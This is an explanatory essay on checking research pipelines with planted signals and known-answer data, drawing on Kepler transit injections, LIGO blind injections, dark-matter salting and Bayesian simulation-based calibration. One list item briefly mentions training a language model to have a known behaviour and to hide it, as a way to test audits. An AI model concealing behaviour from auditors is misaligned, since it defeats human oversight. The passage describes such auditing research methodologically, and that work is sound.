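# Validating experiment pipelines with planted effects and known-answer data

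## What a planted-effect test is and what it can show

A planted-effect test checks an experiment's analysis against a known answer. The experimenter puts a signal of known kind and size into the data, the model or the code, runs the analysis exactly as they would for the real question, and compares the result with the planted signal. A companion test runs the analysis on input that contains no signal, to see whether it reports one anyway. Both tests guard against results, positive or null, that the analysis would produce whether or not the effect was real.

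Suppose a team fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new data), compares it with the original on a benchmark and finds no difference. The two models may really perform the same, or the script may have loaded the same weights twice. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe a real case of this uncertainty in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They fine-tuned models from three companies to reason in Greek, and accuracy barely changed. The best of 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5 on a 1,000-question test, against 77.2 for the base model. For several weeks they blamed the training data and built five more corpora. Then they retrained one version with only the random seed changed, and the score moved by 7.7 points, more than any difference they had been trying to explain. They calculated that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40 training runs per version.

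They found a problem besides noise in a later round, when they re-measured a baseline they already had, the share of answers that lacked the requested format. The new figure was 1.1%, far below the earlier 24%. Rescoring the old outputs gave 24.1% again, so the scorer was not at fault. The cause was a default setting that turned off the model's reasoning. Four GPUs had generated answers in the wrong mode for four hours, and the filename labelled those answers as reasoning. "Nothing crashed, nothing warned," they write. Anyone using that setup to compare how two models reason would have compared them with reasoning off, and could easily have reported no difference.

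### Why such bugs are silent

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) divides bugs into crashes and silent bugs. A crash leaves an error message, and a timer can catch a program that hangs. With a silent bug, the program runs to the end but returns a wrong output or a wrong gradient (the quantity used to adjust the weights during training). Nothing in the result marks it as wrong, so noticing the error requires knowing what the correct result would have been.

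Most of these bugs seem to be outside the model. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for checking PyTorch models before training, examined 28 reproduced bugs from an earlier collection. Thirteen raised an error by themselves, and six were really questions. Of the nine silent bugs, six were in the surrounding code, where the tool could not detect them. One of the six shuffled inputs and labels independently, so that each training example carried some other example's label. A team comparing two network designs with that bug in place would train both on noise, see both score near chance, and conclude that the designs perform equally well. The result was similar in a second collection, where the tool could not detect 15 of 18 silent training errors, though both samples are small. The fault may also be in software that the team did not write. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021),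 a study of 77 such bugs in Keras and TensorFlow, notes that users find it hard to tell their own mistakes from the framework's.

Ordinary software tests give limited assurance that research code is correct. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) reports that AI agents can write thousands of lines of working research code in minutes, while checking them can take days or weeks. It also points out that unit tests (small automatic checks of single functions) confirm expected behaviour without proving that incorrect code would fail them. The agents' own tests are weak evidence too. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend a program in stages, work that passed the agent's final self-test passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for work that failed it.

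### The terms

A *pipeline* is the whole chain from raw data or model outputs to a reported result, including code, settings, scoring and statistics. In a benchmark comparison, it runs from the prompt template to the final table. A *planted effect* is a signal of known kind, size and place that the experimenter adds to check whether the pipeline recovers it. For example, if the experimenter changes 50 of a model's 1,000 scored answers from correct to wrong, the pipeline should report an accuracy five percentage points lower. The *ground truth* is the correct answer against which an output is scored, here the list of the 50 altered items. *Known-answer data* are data for which the pipeline's correct output is known in advance, including data with no effect. For example, if the same file of answers is entered under two model names, the pipeline must report a difference of zero.

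A *positive control* is a run in which a sound pipeline must find something, such as the run with the 50 spoiled answers, and a *negative control* is one in which it must find nothing, such as the run with the duplicated file. In a textbook chapter on validating scientific software, Poldrack compares them to a home COVID test. The control line shows that the test works, and a sample known to be free of the virus should leave the other line blank.

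Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2021), in *Conceptualizing experimental controls using the potential outcomes framework*, define counterparts of negative and positive controls mathematically. Y(w) is the outcome that a given subject would show under treatment w. They call a control "null" if Y(w) = 0 and "non-null" if Y(w) ≠ 0, and prefer these words to "negative" and "positive" because a positive control can lower the outcome. In an experiment on coffee and blood pressure, where Y is the change in pressure, sitting quietly is an example of a null control and taking a drug known to raise blood pressure is an example of a non-null one. A planted effect permits a stricter condition than Y(w) ≠ 0, because the experimenter knows the size of the effect, δ, and can require the pipeline to return δ to within its stated error.

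Some controls rely on existing scientific beliefs instead of planted effects, and those beliefs can be wrong. The clinical AI system in *DoAtlas-1* (2026) uses well-established medical relationships as positive controls and pairs of variables that theory treats as unrelated as negative ones. Schneider (2025), in *The controls that got out of control*, recounts how Tom Cech's laboratory ran a negative control for RNA splicing, leaving out the cell extract thought to cause it, and saw splicing anyway. The lab had found that RNA can catalyse the reaction itself, a discovery that led to a Nobel Prize. Schneider adds that an unexpected control result far more often means a flawed setup.

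An experimenter who planted an effect can be more confident of the right answer, provided that the planting worked. Poldrack asked a coding agent to tidy up a program that adds an artificial disease signal to gene-expression data. When he read the new version, he found that turning on label shuffling would have skipped the step that adds the signal. The pipeline would then have appeared to miss an effect that was never in the data.

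### The four outcomes

| Experimenter planted | Pipeline reported | What this licenses |
|---|---|---|
| An effect | An effect | The pipeline can detect an effect of this kind and size. |
| An effect | Nothing | Something is broken, or the pipeline is too weak for an effect this small. A null result on the real data means little until someone finds out which. |
| Nothing | Nothing | The pipeline does not manufacture findings under these conditions. It may still be unable to detect anything. |
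| Nothing | An effect | Something other than a real effect can produce the finding, so the same finding on real data is not yet evidence. |

A pipeline needs both positive and negative controls. A script that always prints "no difference" passes every negative control, and one that always prints "difference" passes every positive control that requires only a detection. A single run is also weak evidence, because a statistical test at the usual 5% level raises a false alarm in one run out of twenty even when the pipeline works correctly.

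Poldrack gives an example of the table's last row. The task was to tell 16 older people from 16 younger ones by their gene expression. With the age labels shuffled, accuracy should average 50%, and it did (49.8%) when the code selected genes using only the training data. When the code selected genes from the full dataset before splitting it, accuracy on the shuffled labels averaged 61.4%, which would have looked like a modest discovery on real labels.

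A failed control shows that something is wrong but not where. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* explains that a hypothesis yields a prediction only together with background assumptions, so either could be at fault when the prediction fails. Possible causes of a missed planted effect include the analysis code, the scoring, the sample size and, as Poldrack's agent showed, the planting itself. Finding the cause takes further tests on shorter sections of the pipeline.

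A pass shows only that the pipeline can recover the effects the experimenter planted. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tests a method that searches a language model's errors for the kinds of question the model gets wrong. The method recovered a group of related patterns with large effects, but the paper warns that this does not show it could reliably detect a single pattern with a moderate effect. The method's confirmation rule also requires an observed difference of at least ten percentage points, so it would discard a real but smaller weakness.

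The kind of effect planted matters as much as its size, and the best-known dispute over this comes from physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes how Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves and six other experiments found none. Weber's critics fed acoustic pulses of known energy into their detectors and recovered them. Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses, whether he or his critics used it. He had also admitted to a programming error that created false coincidences between his two detectors, and had reported coincidences in data that the detectors had recorded four hours apart. Weber replied that real gravitational pulses might be longer than expected, and that his method suited long pulses better. The sociologist Harry Collins argued more generally that calibrating an instrument with a stand-in signal gives no independent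 reason to trust it, because nobody knows that the real signal resembles the stand-in.

The critics responded to Weber's version by applying his method to their own data and searching specifically for long pulses, and they still found nothing. Allan Franklin, a co-author of the encyclopedia entry, answers Collins that the case is unusual and that the stand-in is clearly adequate in most physics experiments. That seems right for a spectrometer, but it is less reassuring for research on neural networks, where the real target may be a concept inside the network, or a hidden motive, whose form nobody has ever seen.

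### When a null result means something

When a trial finds a new drug no worse than an old one, both drugs may work, or the trial may have been unable to tell a working drug from a useless one. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) therefore accepts such a finding as evidence of efficacy only if the trial had assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish effective treatments from less effective or ineffective ones. Similarly, when a benchmark comparison finds two models equal, the comparison may have been unable to detect a difference between them.

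The point can be put as a ratio. A null result counts as evidence against an effect to the extent that

P(null | no effect) / P(null | effect)

exceeds 1. Take a pipeline that raises false alarms 5% of the time and catches a real effect of the relevant size 90% of the time. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5, which is respectable evidence. Now let a bug erase the effect before the analysis reaches it. The pipeline reports nothing 95% of the time in either case, the ratio is 1, and the null result carries no information. Positive controls estimate the denominator.

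A carefully designed study can still use a measurement that is too insensitive to detect the effect it is looking for. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, asked whether rewriting a verbal theory as explicit instructions leads two language models to build more similar programs from it. The study fixed its analysis in advance, drew its random assignments from a public source and included several controls against false positives. Its verdict was "not supported" in both stages, and a score for whether the two models' programs for the same theory could be matched stayed at chance, between 0.469 and 0.523 against a target of 0.80. The strength of this null result as evidence about the instructions depends on whether the scorer could have detected a match. One way to check is to give the scorer pairs of programs written to behave alike and see whether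 it matches them.

### Where the practice came from, and where an answer can go

Several fields developed these checks independently. Laboratory biologists made positive and negative controls routine. Physicists test a new spectrometer by checking that it reproduces the known spectral lines of hydrogen. Statisticians simulate data from parameters they have chosen, then check whether their methods recover them. Machine learning adopted such checks late. Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, urged the field to copy particle physicists, who estimate the sensitivity of an analysis before collecting any data. They thought it plausible that a significant share of papers claiming state-of-the-art results had no statistical sensitivity to the improvements they reported. The 7.7-point swing in the Greek study suggests that their concern still applies.

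An experimenter can plant an answer at several points, and the choice decides which part of the pipeline gets a test.

- Adding a signal to real data, sometimes without telling the analysts (a blind injection), tests the pipeline against real noise and real defects in the data. It leaves open whether the true effect looks like the added one.
- Simulating a whole dataset gives complete control over the truth and tests the statistical machinery, including Bayesian software through simulation-based calibration. It cannot show that real data behave like the simulation.
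- Building known contents into a network's weights or activations tests the methods that claim to read them. Networks that acquired their contents through ordinary training may be harder to read.
- Training a language model to have a known behaviour, and perhaps to hide it, tests a whole audit, including the judgement of the people who carry it out. A flaw that arose by accident may leave different traces.
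- Putting a bug into the code, or giving a grader answers of known quality, tests the checks and the scoring. It says little about kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant.

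## Adding known signals to real data

An injection-recovery test adds signals of known size to real data and counts how many of them the pipeline finds. Astronomers have developed the method furthest, because they cannot tell how common a type of object is without knowing how many they missed.

NASA's Kepler space telescope is a well-documented case. From 2009 to 2013 it recorded the brightness of about 200,000 stars so that astronomers could look for transits, the slight dimming each time a planet crosses in front of its star. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2017) presents the final catalogue, Data Release 25, with 4,034 planet candidates. A planet with a one-year orbit transits only three or four times in four years, so planets like Earth are at the edge of what Kepler could detect. A raw count of them means little without an estimate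 of how many the search missed.

### From planted transits to a recovery curve

Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2020) made that estimate for the search software in *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV*. They planted one artificial planet in the data for each of 146,295 stars. For most stars, they drew the orbital period evenly from 0.5 to 500 days, then set the planet's radius so that the expected signal strength fell between 0 and 20. Signal strength is the combined significance of all the planet's transits, in multiples of the noise. The search ignores anything below 7.1, so the planted signals ranged from undetectable to obvious. Real planets have a very different mix of periods, but this matters little as long as the results are reported by period and strength rather than as one average.

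They added the transits to the pixel values, before the software had combined the pixels into a light curve (a star's brightness over time). Planting a signal this early tests the brightness measurement and the noise correction as well as the search. It also takes a lot of computing, so each star got only one. In a version that needed less computing per trial, the Kepler team added transits to finished light curves, about 600,000 times for each of roughly 100 stars and about 2,000 times for each of some 30,000. These trials skipped the early stages, but they showed that recovery depends on how a star's noise is correlated over time, an effect that had been averaged out with only one plant per star. In a benchmark comparison, the model's raw output corresponds to the pixels. Spoiling answers in the raw output instead of in the table of scores tests the answer parser too.

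The pipeline must then run exactly as it does on the real data. Recovery had varied significantly between versions of Kepler's software, so Christiansen and colleagues insist that each catalogue needs recovery rates measured with the version that produced it. For example, a bug in the final version let through 1,498 three-transit detections that the search should have vetoed. The software used for the light-curve injections did not have the bug, so its recovery rates did not apply to those detections, and Thompson and colleagues left the detections out of the analysis.

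The test also needs a definition of recovery. Under Kepler's rule, a detection counted if its period matched the planted one to within 0.2% and at least a quarter of the transits coincided. If the periods agreed less well, 70% of the transits had to coincide. The rule also allowed for detections at simple multiples of the true period, such as half or double, so finding the right planet at twice its period did not count as a miss. A looser rule would count accidental matches as recoveries.

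The last step is to plot the fraction recovered against signal strength. Christiansen and colleagues fitted the points with a curve that climbs from zero to a plateau:

p(x) = c / (bᵃ Γ(a)) × ∫₀ˣ tᵃ⁻¹ e^(−t/b) dt

Here x is the expected strength, c is the height of the plateau, Γ is the gamma function, and a and b set where the curve rises and how steeply. For stars with well-behaved noise, and planets with at least four transits and periods under 350 days, the fitted values are a = 33.54, b = 0.2478 and c = 97.31%. With those values, the pipeline recovers about 20% of signals at the cut-off of 7.1, 50% at 8.3 and 85% at 10. An ideal search in purely random noise would recover half at 7.1. Kepler's pipeline recovers fewer partly because it tries a finite grid of periods and durations, and a planted transit rarely matches any of them exactly.

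In total the pipeline recovered 45,281 of the 146,295 planets, or 31%. This is a poor summary of its performance, since the team had deliberately made many of the planets too faint to find. The plateau for strong signals says more:

| Strong signals, by group | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Periods up to 300 days | 95–96% |
| Longest periods | 87–91% |
| Stars with little correlated noise | 97% |
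| Stars with much correlated noise | 90% |
| Faintest stars | 81% |

Recovery also dipped slightly at periods under 50 days, because a step that removes regular oscillations from the light curve removes some short-period planets too. Recovery was about as good in the parts of the camera that produce many spurious long-period signals as it was elsewhere, although the team had expected those signals to crowd out the planted ones.

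### Measuring false alarms in the same catalogue

The search returned 32,534 periodic dips in the real data, far more than planets could explain. A program called the Robovetter sorted them into planet candidates and false positives. People had done this for the early catalogues, but no team could judge tens of thousands of artificial signals exactly as it had judged the real ones. Christiansen and colleagues call removing people from the process the most important step towards measuring it.

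Thompson and colleagues ran the Robovetter on the planted planets that the search had recovered. Its vetting rules passed 85.2% of them and rejected the other 14.8%. An injection test that stopped at the search stage would have missed this loss.

To count false alarms, the team needed Kepler data with the planets removed and the noise left in. They used two methods, inversion and scrambling. Inversion flips each light curve upside down, so transits become brightenings, which the search ignores, while noise that swings equally in both directions still produces dips. Scrambling puts the years of data in reverse order, from fourth to first, so transits no longer recur at regular intervals, but effects tied to the telescope's seasons still occur in the same seasons.

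*A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (Bryson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) explains that inversion and scrambling preserve different kinds of noise. Bands of electrical interference drifted across some of Kepler's detectors as the telescope's temperature changed over its 372-day orbit, producing a pile-up of false signals at that period. Inversion reproduces this pile-up. Scrambling reproduces the broader spread of false alarms that arise when unrelated dips happen to line up. Inversion cannot reproduce the sudden loss of a pixel's sensitivity after a cosmic-ray hit, because that change is always a drop.

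Both datasets needed cleaning. For example, the shoulders of an inverted eclipse can look like a transit, so the team dropped every signal from stars with known eclipses or planet candidates. Keeping those signals would have made the Robovetter look better than it was, because it rejects inverted transits easily. The Robovetter rejected 99.6% of the 28,735 false alarms that remained and passed the other 119.

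Even so, many of the faintest candidates are probably noise. Thompson and colleagues define a catalogue's reliability, R, as the share of its candidates that noise did not cause, and estimate it as

R = 1 − (N_FP / N_PC) × (1 − E) / E

where E is the share of simulated false alarms that the Robovetter rejected, and N_FP and N_PC are the numbers of real detections that it rejected and accepted. For weak signals with periods above 200 days, E was 98.8%. But in that group the Robovetter had rejected roughly 50 detections for every one it accepted, so a leak of 1.2% let in about 0.6 false alarms per candidate. Reliability came to about 37%. The estimate also depends heavily on the known-answer data. Using only inverted light curves gives 24%, and using only scrambled ones gives 51%.

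### Trading completeness for reliability

Stricter vetting removes more noise but also more real planets. Earlier Kepler catalogues favoured completeness, the share of real planets that end up as candidates. For the final catalogue, the team accepted losing some real planets to keep noise out. They used a computer search to find the thresholds that passed the most planted planets and rejected the most simulated false alarms, then adjusted them by hand to try to keep completeness above 70% at long orbital periods.

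The Robovetter wrongly rejected Kepler-10b, a rocky planet that circles its star every 0.84 days and whose existence is not in doubt. An early processing step distorts strong signals with such short periods, and the team had tuned the transit-shape test for long periods. In all, the Robovetter rejected 44 of 2,279 confirmed planets, though a few of those confirmations may be wrong.

Astronomers can choose a different balance by setting a minimum for the score the Robovetter gives each signal, which is the share of 10,000 runs with slightly altered measurements in which the signal passes. Among weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days, a minimum score of 0.6 raises reliability to 85% and still keeps more than half of the planted planets. Thompson and colleagues also corrected the number of candidates for both kinds of error, multiplying it by reliability and dividing by completeness. The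 corrected number hardly changed with the minimum score, which is a good sign because a sound correction should give the same answer however strict the vetting. However, the team used the same artificial signals to tune the thresholds and to measure performance, which may make the figures somewhat too favourable.

Kepler was built to find out how common planets like Earth are, and the answer depends heavily on these corrections. For stars similar to the Sun or somewhat cooler, Bryson and colleagues estimated the number of planets per star with a size and orbital period within 20% of Earth's. They got 0.034 without a correction for reliability and 0.015 with it.

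These rates apply only to planets like the planted ones, which all had strictly regular transits. Planets that orbit a pair of stars have less regular transits, and Kepler's search is unsuited to finding them. The catalogue contains none of the confirmed planets of this kind, and the recovery curve does not account for their absence.

### Hiding the signal from the analysts

The Kepler team was able to take people out of its pipeline. Where experts still judge each candidate, the test must also cover their hopes and doubts. A planted signal does this properly only if the experts don't know about it, which is why teams use blind injections.

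The best-known example comes from LIGO, a pair of American detectors that look for gravitational waves by measuring tiny changes in the distances between mirrors. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to plant a signal. A software injection adds numbers to the recorded data, which is easy to repeat thousands of times. A hardware injection pushes a mirror to imitate a passing wave, so it tests the instrument and its calibration as well as the analysis. For a blind injection, a small team made a hardware injection and told nobody else.

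On 16 September 2010, both LIGO detectors recorded what looked like a neutron star spiralling into a black hole. Scientists nicknamed the event the "Big Dog". Fairhurst's *The Big Dog “GW event”!* gives its strength as 15 times the noise in one detector and 10 times in the other. The partner detector Virgo, in Italy, registered nothing above its threshold. A rapid search flagged the event within minutes, and several telescopes photographed parts of the sky from which the wave might have come but found nothing.

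The analysts looked for an instrumental cause and found none. To estimate how often noise alone would produce such a match, they shifted one detector's data in time relative to the other's, so that no real wave could line up, and counted the coincidences that remained. They estimated a rate of less than once in 7,000 years. The collaboration wrote and approved a discovery paper. Shortly afterwards, at a meeting in Arcadia, California, the management revealed that the signal had been planted, which the scientists had known all along was possible.

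A single hidden signal is not enough to measure a recovery rate, but this one did reveal faults in the searches. Hayama (端山, 2011), in *Blind Injection Studies in LVC*, reports that two other searches missed it because of a burst of noise in one detector nine seconds earlier. The burst spoiled one search's estimate of the background, and the other search picked out the burst instead of the signal. When the analysts directed that search to the right moment, the signal showed clearly. A third search, designed for short bursts of any shape, picked up the event, but its analysis put the rate of such events from noise at one every 3.27 years, too often to count as a detection.

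The planting itself also went wrong, as it nearly did in Poldrack's gene-expression program. According to Hayama, the injection team had generated the signal with old code that reversed its sign in one data stream. A reversed sign leaves the signal just as strong in that detector, so a search can still find it, but it can mislead any calculation that compares the detectors, such as locating the wave's source in the sky. The analysts had to repeat their work with the sign corrected.

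Hayama also describes a less famous blind injection from the same period, which imitated the steady wave from a spinning neutron star but lasted only about 20 days. The existing pipeline could not detect such a short signal with its usual observation interval, but a follow-up search in a narrow frequency band could. Someone disclosed the injection before the analysis was finished, so it could still test the software but no longer the people.

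LIGO later stopped making blind injections. Biwer and colleagues reported in December 2016 that the team had made none during the upgraded detectors' first observing run and had no plans for more. By then LIGO had detected real mergers, which may have made blind injections seem less necessary. The team continued to make hardware injections that were not secret. After a candidate detection, for example, it repeatedly plants similar signals to check that the analyses recover them correctly.

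### Salting a search for dark matter

Some dark-matter experiments hide many artificial events in their data, which physicists call salting. These experiments look for rare collisions between dark-matter particles and atoms in a detector, and the result depends on cuts, the rules for discarding events that look like background. An analyst who can see which events survive may adjust the cuts, even unconsciously, until the answer looks right, so salt is added to hide how many of the surviving events are real.

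Agnese, Aralis and colleagues (2018), in *Search for low-mass dark matter with CDMSlite using a profile likelihood fit*, salted data from a germanium detector by replacing some real events with artificial ones. They chose this over hiding all events in the energy range of interest because the detector's noise changed over time and they wanted to monitor it throughout. The analysts knew the procedure and that between 280 and 840 events would be replaced, but not the actual number, 393, or the distribution of energies.

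Each artificial event combined real detector noise with pulse shapes scaled to match calibration events. An experienced volunteer compared the salt with the real data before its release, and the team fixed any problems this revealed and started again. The volunteer then took no further part in the analysis. Replacing real events, rather than only adding artificial ones, kept the sequence of event numbers intact. It also discouraged analysts from fitting the cuts too closely to the events they could see, since an unknown number of unseen events would return at the end. After the cuts, 105 artificial events remained in the signal region. When the team restored the originals, 401 real events passed. The final fit found no evidence of dark matter.

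In *Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure*, Akerib, Alsum and colleagues (2016) added fake events, called salt, to data from LUX, a detector holding 250 kg of liquid xenon. A collision in the liquid produces a flash of light, then a second flash when the freed electrons reach the gas above. The team made the salt by pairing flashes from calibration data so that they looked like dark-matter events. A person outside the collaboration kept the times of the fake events secret until the analysts had fixed their cuts and statistical models.

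When the team removed the salt, they found two unforeseen kinds of background event. In one, about 80% of the light from the first flash had landed on a single sensor at the edge of the array, as it might if light had leaked in from outside the main chamber. The other looked like energy released in the gas. The team added two cuts to remove these events. Salting is meant to prevent rule changes after unblinding, but the team disclosed the change, tuned the cuts only on calibration data and checked that each kept more than 99% of good events.

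LUX's salt could not have revealed these events. It was designed to resemble the expected signal, so it could test whether the cuts kept dark matter events, but it contained no examples of backgrounds that nobody had anticipated. It may even have delayed their discovery, because an odd event near the signal region could have been salt. Finding such backgrounds requires tests on data with no effect or a close look at the events that survive the cuts.

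### Plants that outlive their test

A planted signal can also cause trouble years after the test. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) ran a modern search program on LIGO data from 2005 to 2010 to see how much the software had improved. They left out every documented injection and checked LIGO's internal records for others. The program then reported what looked like two neutron stars merging on 5 June 2007. It estimated that noise would produce an event this convincing about once in 1.2 billion years (8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ times a year). The older programs could not have found the event because they needed data from at least two detectors, and only one was running at the time.

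A burst of noise at almost exactly the moment of the apparent merger made the team suspicious, so they obtained unpublished records of the commands sent to the detector's mirrors. The channel that LIGO had used for blind injections contained the same rising signal at the same time. The signal was a hardware injection missing from the public list, and the burst may have come from cutting the artificial wave off too early. The program's statistics were right, since noise had not produced the signal, but a false-alarm rate compares a signal only with noise, so it cannot distinguish a real wave from a good imitation. Two other candidates in the old data remain unexplained, and the records show no injection at those times.

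Fong and colleagues reused the Big Dog, which LIGO had documented, to test the new program. They obtained a false-alarm rate of 2.72 × 10⁻²³ a year, against 1.43 × 10⁻⁴ from the original search. They also used the planted source's known distance to help estimate that the new program detects about 55 times as many signals at the original search's level of confidence.

Experimenters should therefore log every planted effect and be able to remove it. The log should give the effect's location, size and purpose, and the version of the code that made it. For a blind test, someone outside the analysis can hold the log, as in LUX, but it has to exist from the start. Removal is easy if the experimenter keeps the original data, as the CDMSlite team did. For a benchmark, this means writing the spoiled answers to a separate file instead of overwriting the real ones. A hardware injection is harder to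 undo because no clean recording of that period exists, so analysts usually have to discard the data.

Fong and colleagues suggest that the 2007 injection may not have been listed because no search at the time could have found it. A log should include planted signals that the current pipeline cannot detect, since a later pipeline might find them.

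## Simulating whole datasets from known parameters

An injection-recovery test uses real noise, but the experimenter knows only the part of the data that they added. An experimenter who simulates the whole dataset knows the true value of everything the analysis estimates, and can generate as many datasets as they have time to analyse. In the simplest test of this kind, *parameter recovery*, the experimenter chooses values for the model's parameters, generates data from them, fits the model to the data, and compares the estimates with the chosen values.

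Statisticians have developed these tests furthest for Bayesian software, where errors are especially hard to see. A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes which parameter values are plausible before anyone sees the data. A data model gives the *likelihood*, the probability of the data for each parameter value. Combining the two gives the *posterior*, the distribution of the parameters given the data. Most realistic models have no formula for the posterior, so programs such as Stan approximate it with thousands of random draws. The program nearly always returns some draws, and usually nobody knows the correct posterior to compare them with.

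### Why a single recovery can mislead

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. The prior for a parameter μ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and a single measurement y is normal with mean μ and variance 1. The experimenter sets μ = 0 and happens to simulate y = 2.1. That is unlucky but not extraordinary, since a value at least this far from zero turns up about once in 28 tries. Now compare a correct program with one that wrongly uses a variance of 10 in both places:

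| Program | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Distance from the mean to the truth | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (variances of 1) | 1.05 | 0.71 | 1.5 standard deviations | 0.14 to 1.96 |
| Wrong (variances of 10) | 1.05 | 2.24 | 0.47 standard deviations | −1.82 to 3.92 |

The wrong program looks better. Its interval contains the true value of 0, and the correct program's interval does not. (Talts and colleagues give the standard deviations as 0.5 and 5, which are really the variances, so they place the truth more than two standard deviations away. The argument survives the correction.)

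Repeating the test helps because a correct program's 90% intervals should miss the true value in about 10% of runs. Helzner (2026) did this in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* before analysing decisions by two language models. Helzner drew 50 sets of true parameter values from the prior, simulated choices from each set and fitted the model to each simulated dataset. The 90% intervals for the main parameter, which measures how closely a decision-maker's choices follow expected utility, contained the true value in 45 of the 50 runs, the expected number.

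Counting how often the 90% intervals contain the true value doesn't test the other intervals. A program could get its 90% intervals right and its 50% intervals wrong. The result also depends on which true values the experimenter tries, because an algorithm can work well for some and badly for others.

### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) deals with both problems. It takes the true values from the prior and checks intervals of every width at once. Talts and colleagues set it out as follows:

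1. Draw a true value θ̃ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset ỹ from the data model, using θ̃.
3. Run the software on ỹ to get L posterior draws, θ₁ to θ_L.
4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than θ̃. This count is the rank, r, a whole number from 0 to L.
5. Repeat N times and plot the ranks in a histogram, with a separate histogram for each parameter.

If the software is right, every rank from 0 to L is equally likely. The reason is that the joint probability of the true value and the data can take two forms:

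p(θ̃) p(ỹ | θ̃) = p(ỹ) p(θ̃ | ỹ)

The left side describes how the experimenter made the pair, drawing the parameter first and then the data. The right side describes the same pair as if the data had come first and the parameter had then been drawn from the posterior. So once ỹ is fixed, θ̃ is a draw from the posterior. If the software works, its L draws come from that posterior too. The true value and the software's draws are then L + 1 independent draws from one distribution, so when they are sorted, the true value has probability 1/(L + 1) of taking each rank. The argument works for any model and doesn't require knowing the correct posterior.

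A few dozen simulations would be enough for SBC to catch the wrong program in the example above. The program's posteriors are centred correctly but about three times too wide, so the true value nearly always falls near the middle of the draws. With 100 draws per dataset, about 95% of the ranks would lie between 27 and 73, a range that should contain fewer than half of them.

Detecting smaller errors takes more simulations. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 per histogram bar, or 640 for a histogram with 32 bars. If the pipeline is correct, each bar should hold about 20 ranks, with 99% of bars falling between roughly 10 and 32. They shade this range on the plot so that readers do not mistake ordinary variation for a fault. They also prefer 1,023 posterior draws to 1,000, because the resulting 1,024 possible ranks divide evenly into bars.

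The shape of the histogram gives a clue to the fault:

| Histogram | Likely fault | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | Posteriors too narrow | The true value falls beyond most of the draws too often. |
| Hump in the middle | Posteriors too wide | The true value is rarely near the edge of the draws. |
| Too many low ranks | Estimates too high | Most draws are larger than the true value. |
| Too many high ranks | Estimates too low | Most draws are smaller than the true value. |

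Talts and colleagues produced a U shape by simulating a regression slope from a prior with a standard deviation of 10 and fitting the model with a standard deviation of 1. The software computed its posteriors correctly, but for a different model from the one that generated the data. They also found that ADVI, a fast approximate method, gave strongly biased estimates of the slope in a simple linear regression. Stan's main algorithm passed the check on the same regression.

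A histogram of ranks can hide a small bias. INLA, another fast approximation, seemed to pass the histogram check after 1,000 simulations with a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, but a cumulative plot of the same ranks showed slightly too many low ones. Talts and colleagues considered the approximation good enough for Kenya, where prevalence was about 5.4%, but not for a country like Australia, where it was 0.1% and a similar survey would find too few cases.

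Simulation-based calibration (SBC) requires the simulator, the code that describes the model and the algorithm that fits it to agree. A failure shows that at least one of them disagrees with the others, but not which one. In practice, researchers usually trust two of the three and use SBC to test the third.

### A check that failed correct code

SBC replaced an older, flawed test. Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006), in *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*, simulated datasets in the same way but recorded a quantile, the share of posterior draws below the true value. They converted each quantile q to a normal score, Φ⁻¹(q), summed the squared scores and compared the sum with a chi-squared distribution. The test caught two bugs they had planted in a program for grouped data, with only 20 simulations. One bug used the total sample size where the formula needed the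 size of each group, and the other used 5 where it needed 5².

Problems with the test appeared when other people used it. Simpson (2018), one of Talts's co-authors, recounts in *better check yo self wreck yo self* that the team wanted to use it to compare models in Stan and another program, BUGS, but got bad results "even when we ran it on models that we knew worked". Running such a test on correct software is a negative control, which the 2006 test failed.

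One cause was that the quantiles are uniform only with infinitely many draws. With L draws, a quantile can take only L + 1 values, including 0 and 1. Correct software produces a 0 or 1 in 2 out of every L + 1 runs on average, or about one run in 50 when L = 100. The normal score of 0 or 1 is infinite, so a single such run makes the total infinite. Cook and colleagues took 5,000 draws for each of their 20 datasets, so they would rarely have encountered this.

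The other cause was autocorrelation. Stan and BUGS generate each draw from the previous one, so successive draws are similar and cluster together. The true value then falls outside the whole cluster too often, which produces spikes at the ends of the histogram. In *Cook et al spike at 0*, a thread on Stan's forum about these spikes, someone suggested plotting the quantiles next to truly uniform random numbers, with neither labelled, and was told that the two were "a little bit too easy to differentiate".

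Gelman published a correction in 2017. Talts and colleagues fixed the first problem by using ranks, which are exactly uniform for any number of independent draws. They addressed the second by thinning the draws. Stan estimates how many independent draws would carry the same information as the correlated ones. If 4,000 correlated draws carry as much information as 400 independent ones, the experimenter keeps every tenth draw. Some correlation remains, but the spikes disappeared in the experiments Talts and colleagues ran.

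### Software that ignores the data

The corrected test still missed some bugs. Suppose a bug makes the software discard the data and return draws from the prior. The true value also came from the prior, so it is again one of L + 1 draws from the same distribution. The ranks are therefore uniform, and the software passes the test even though it ignores the data.

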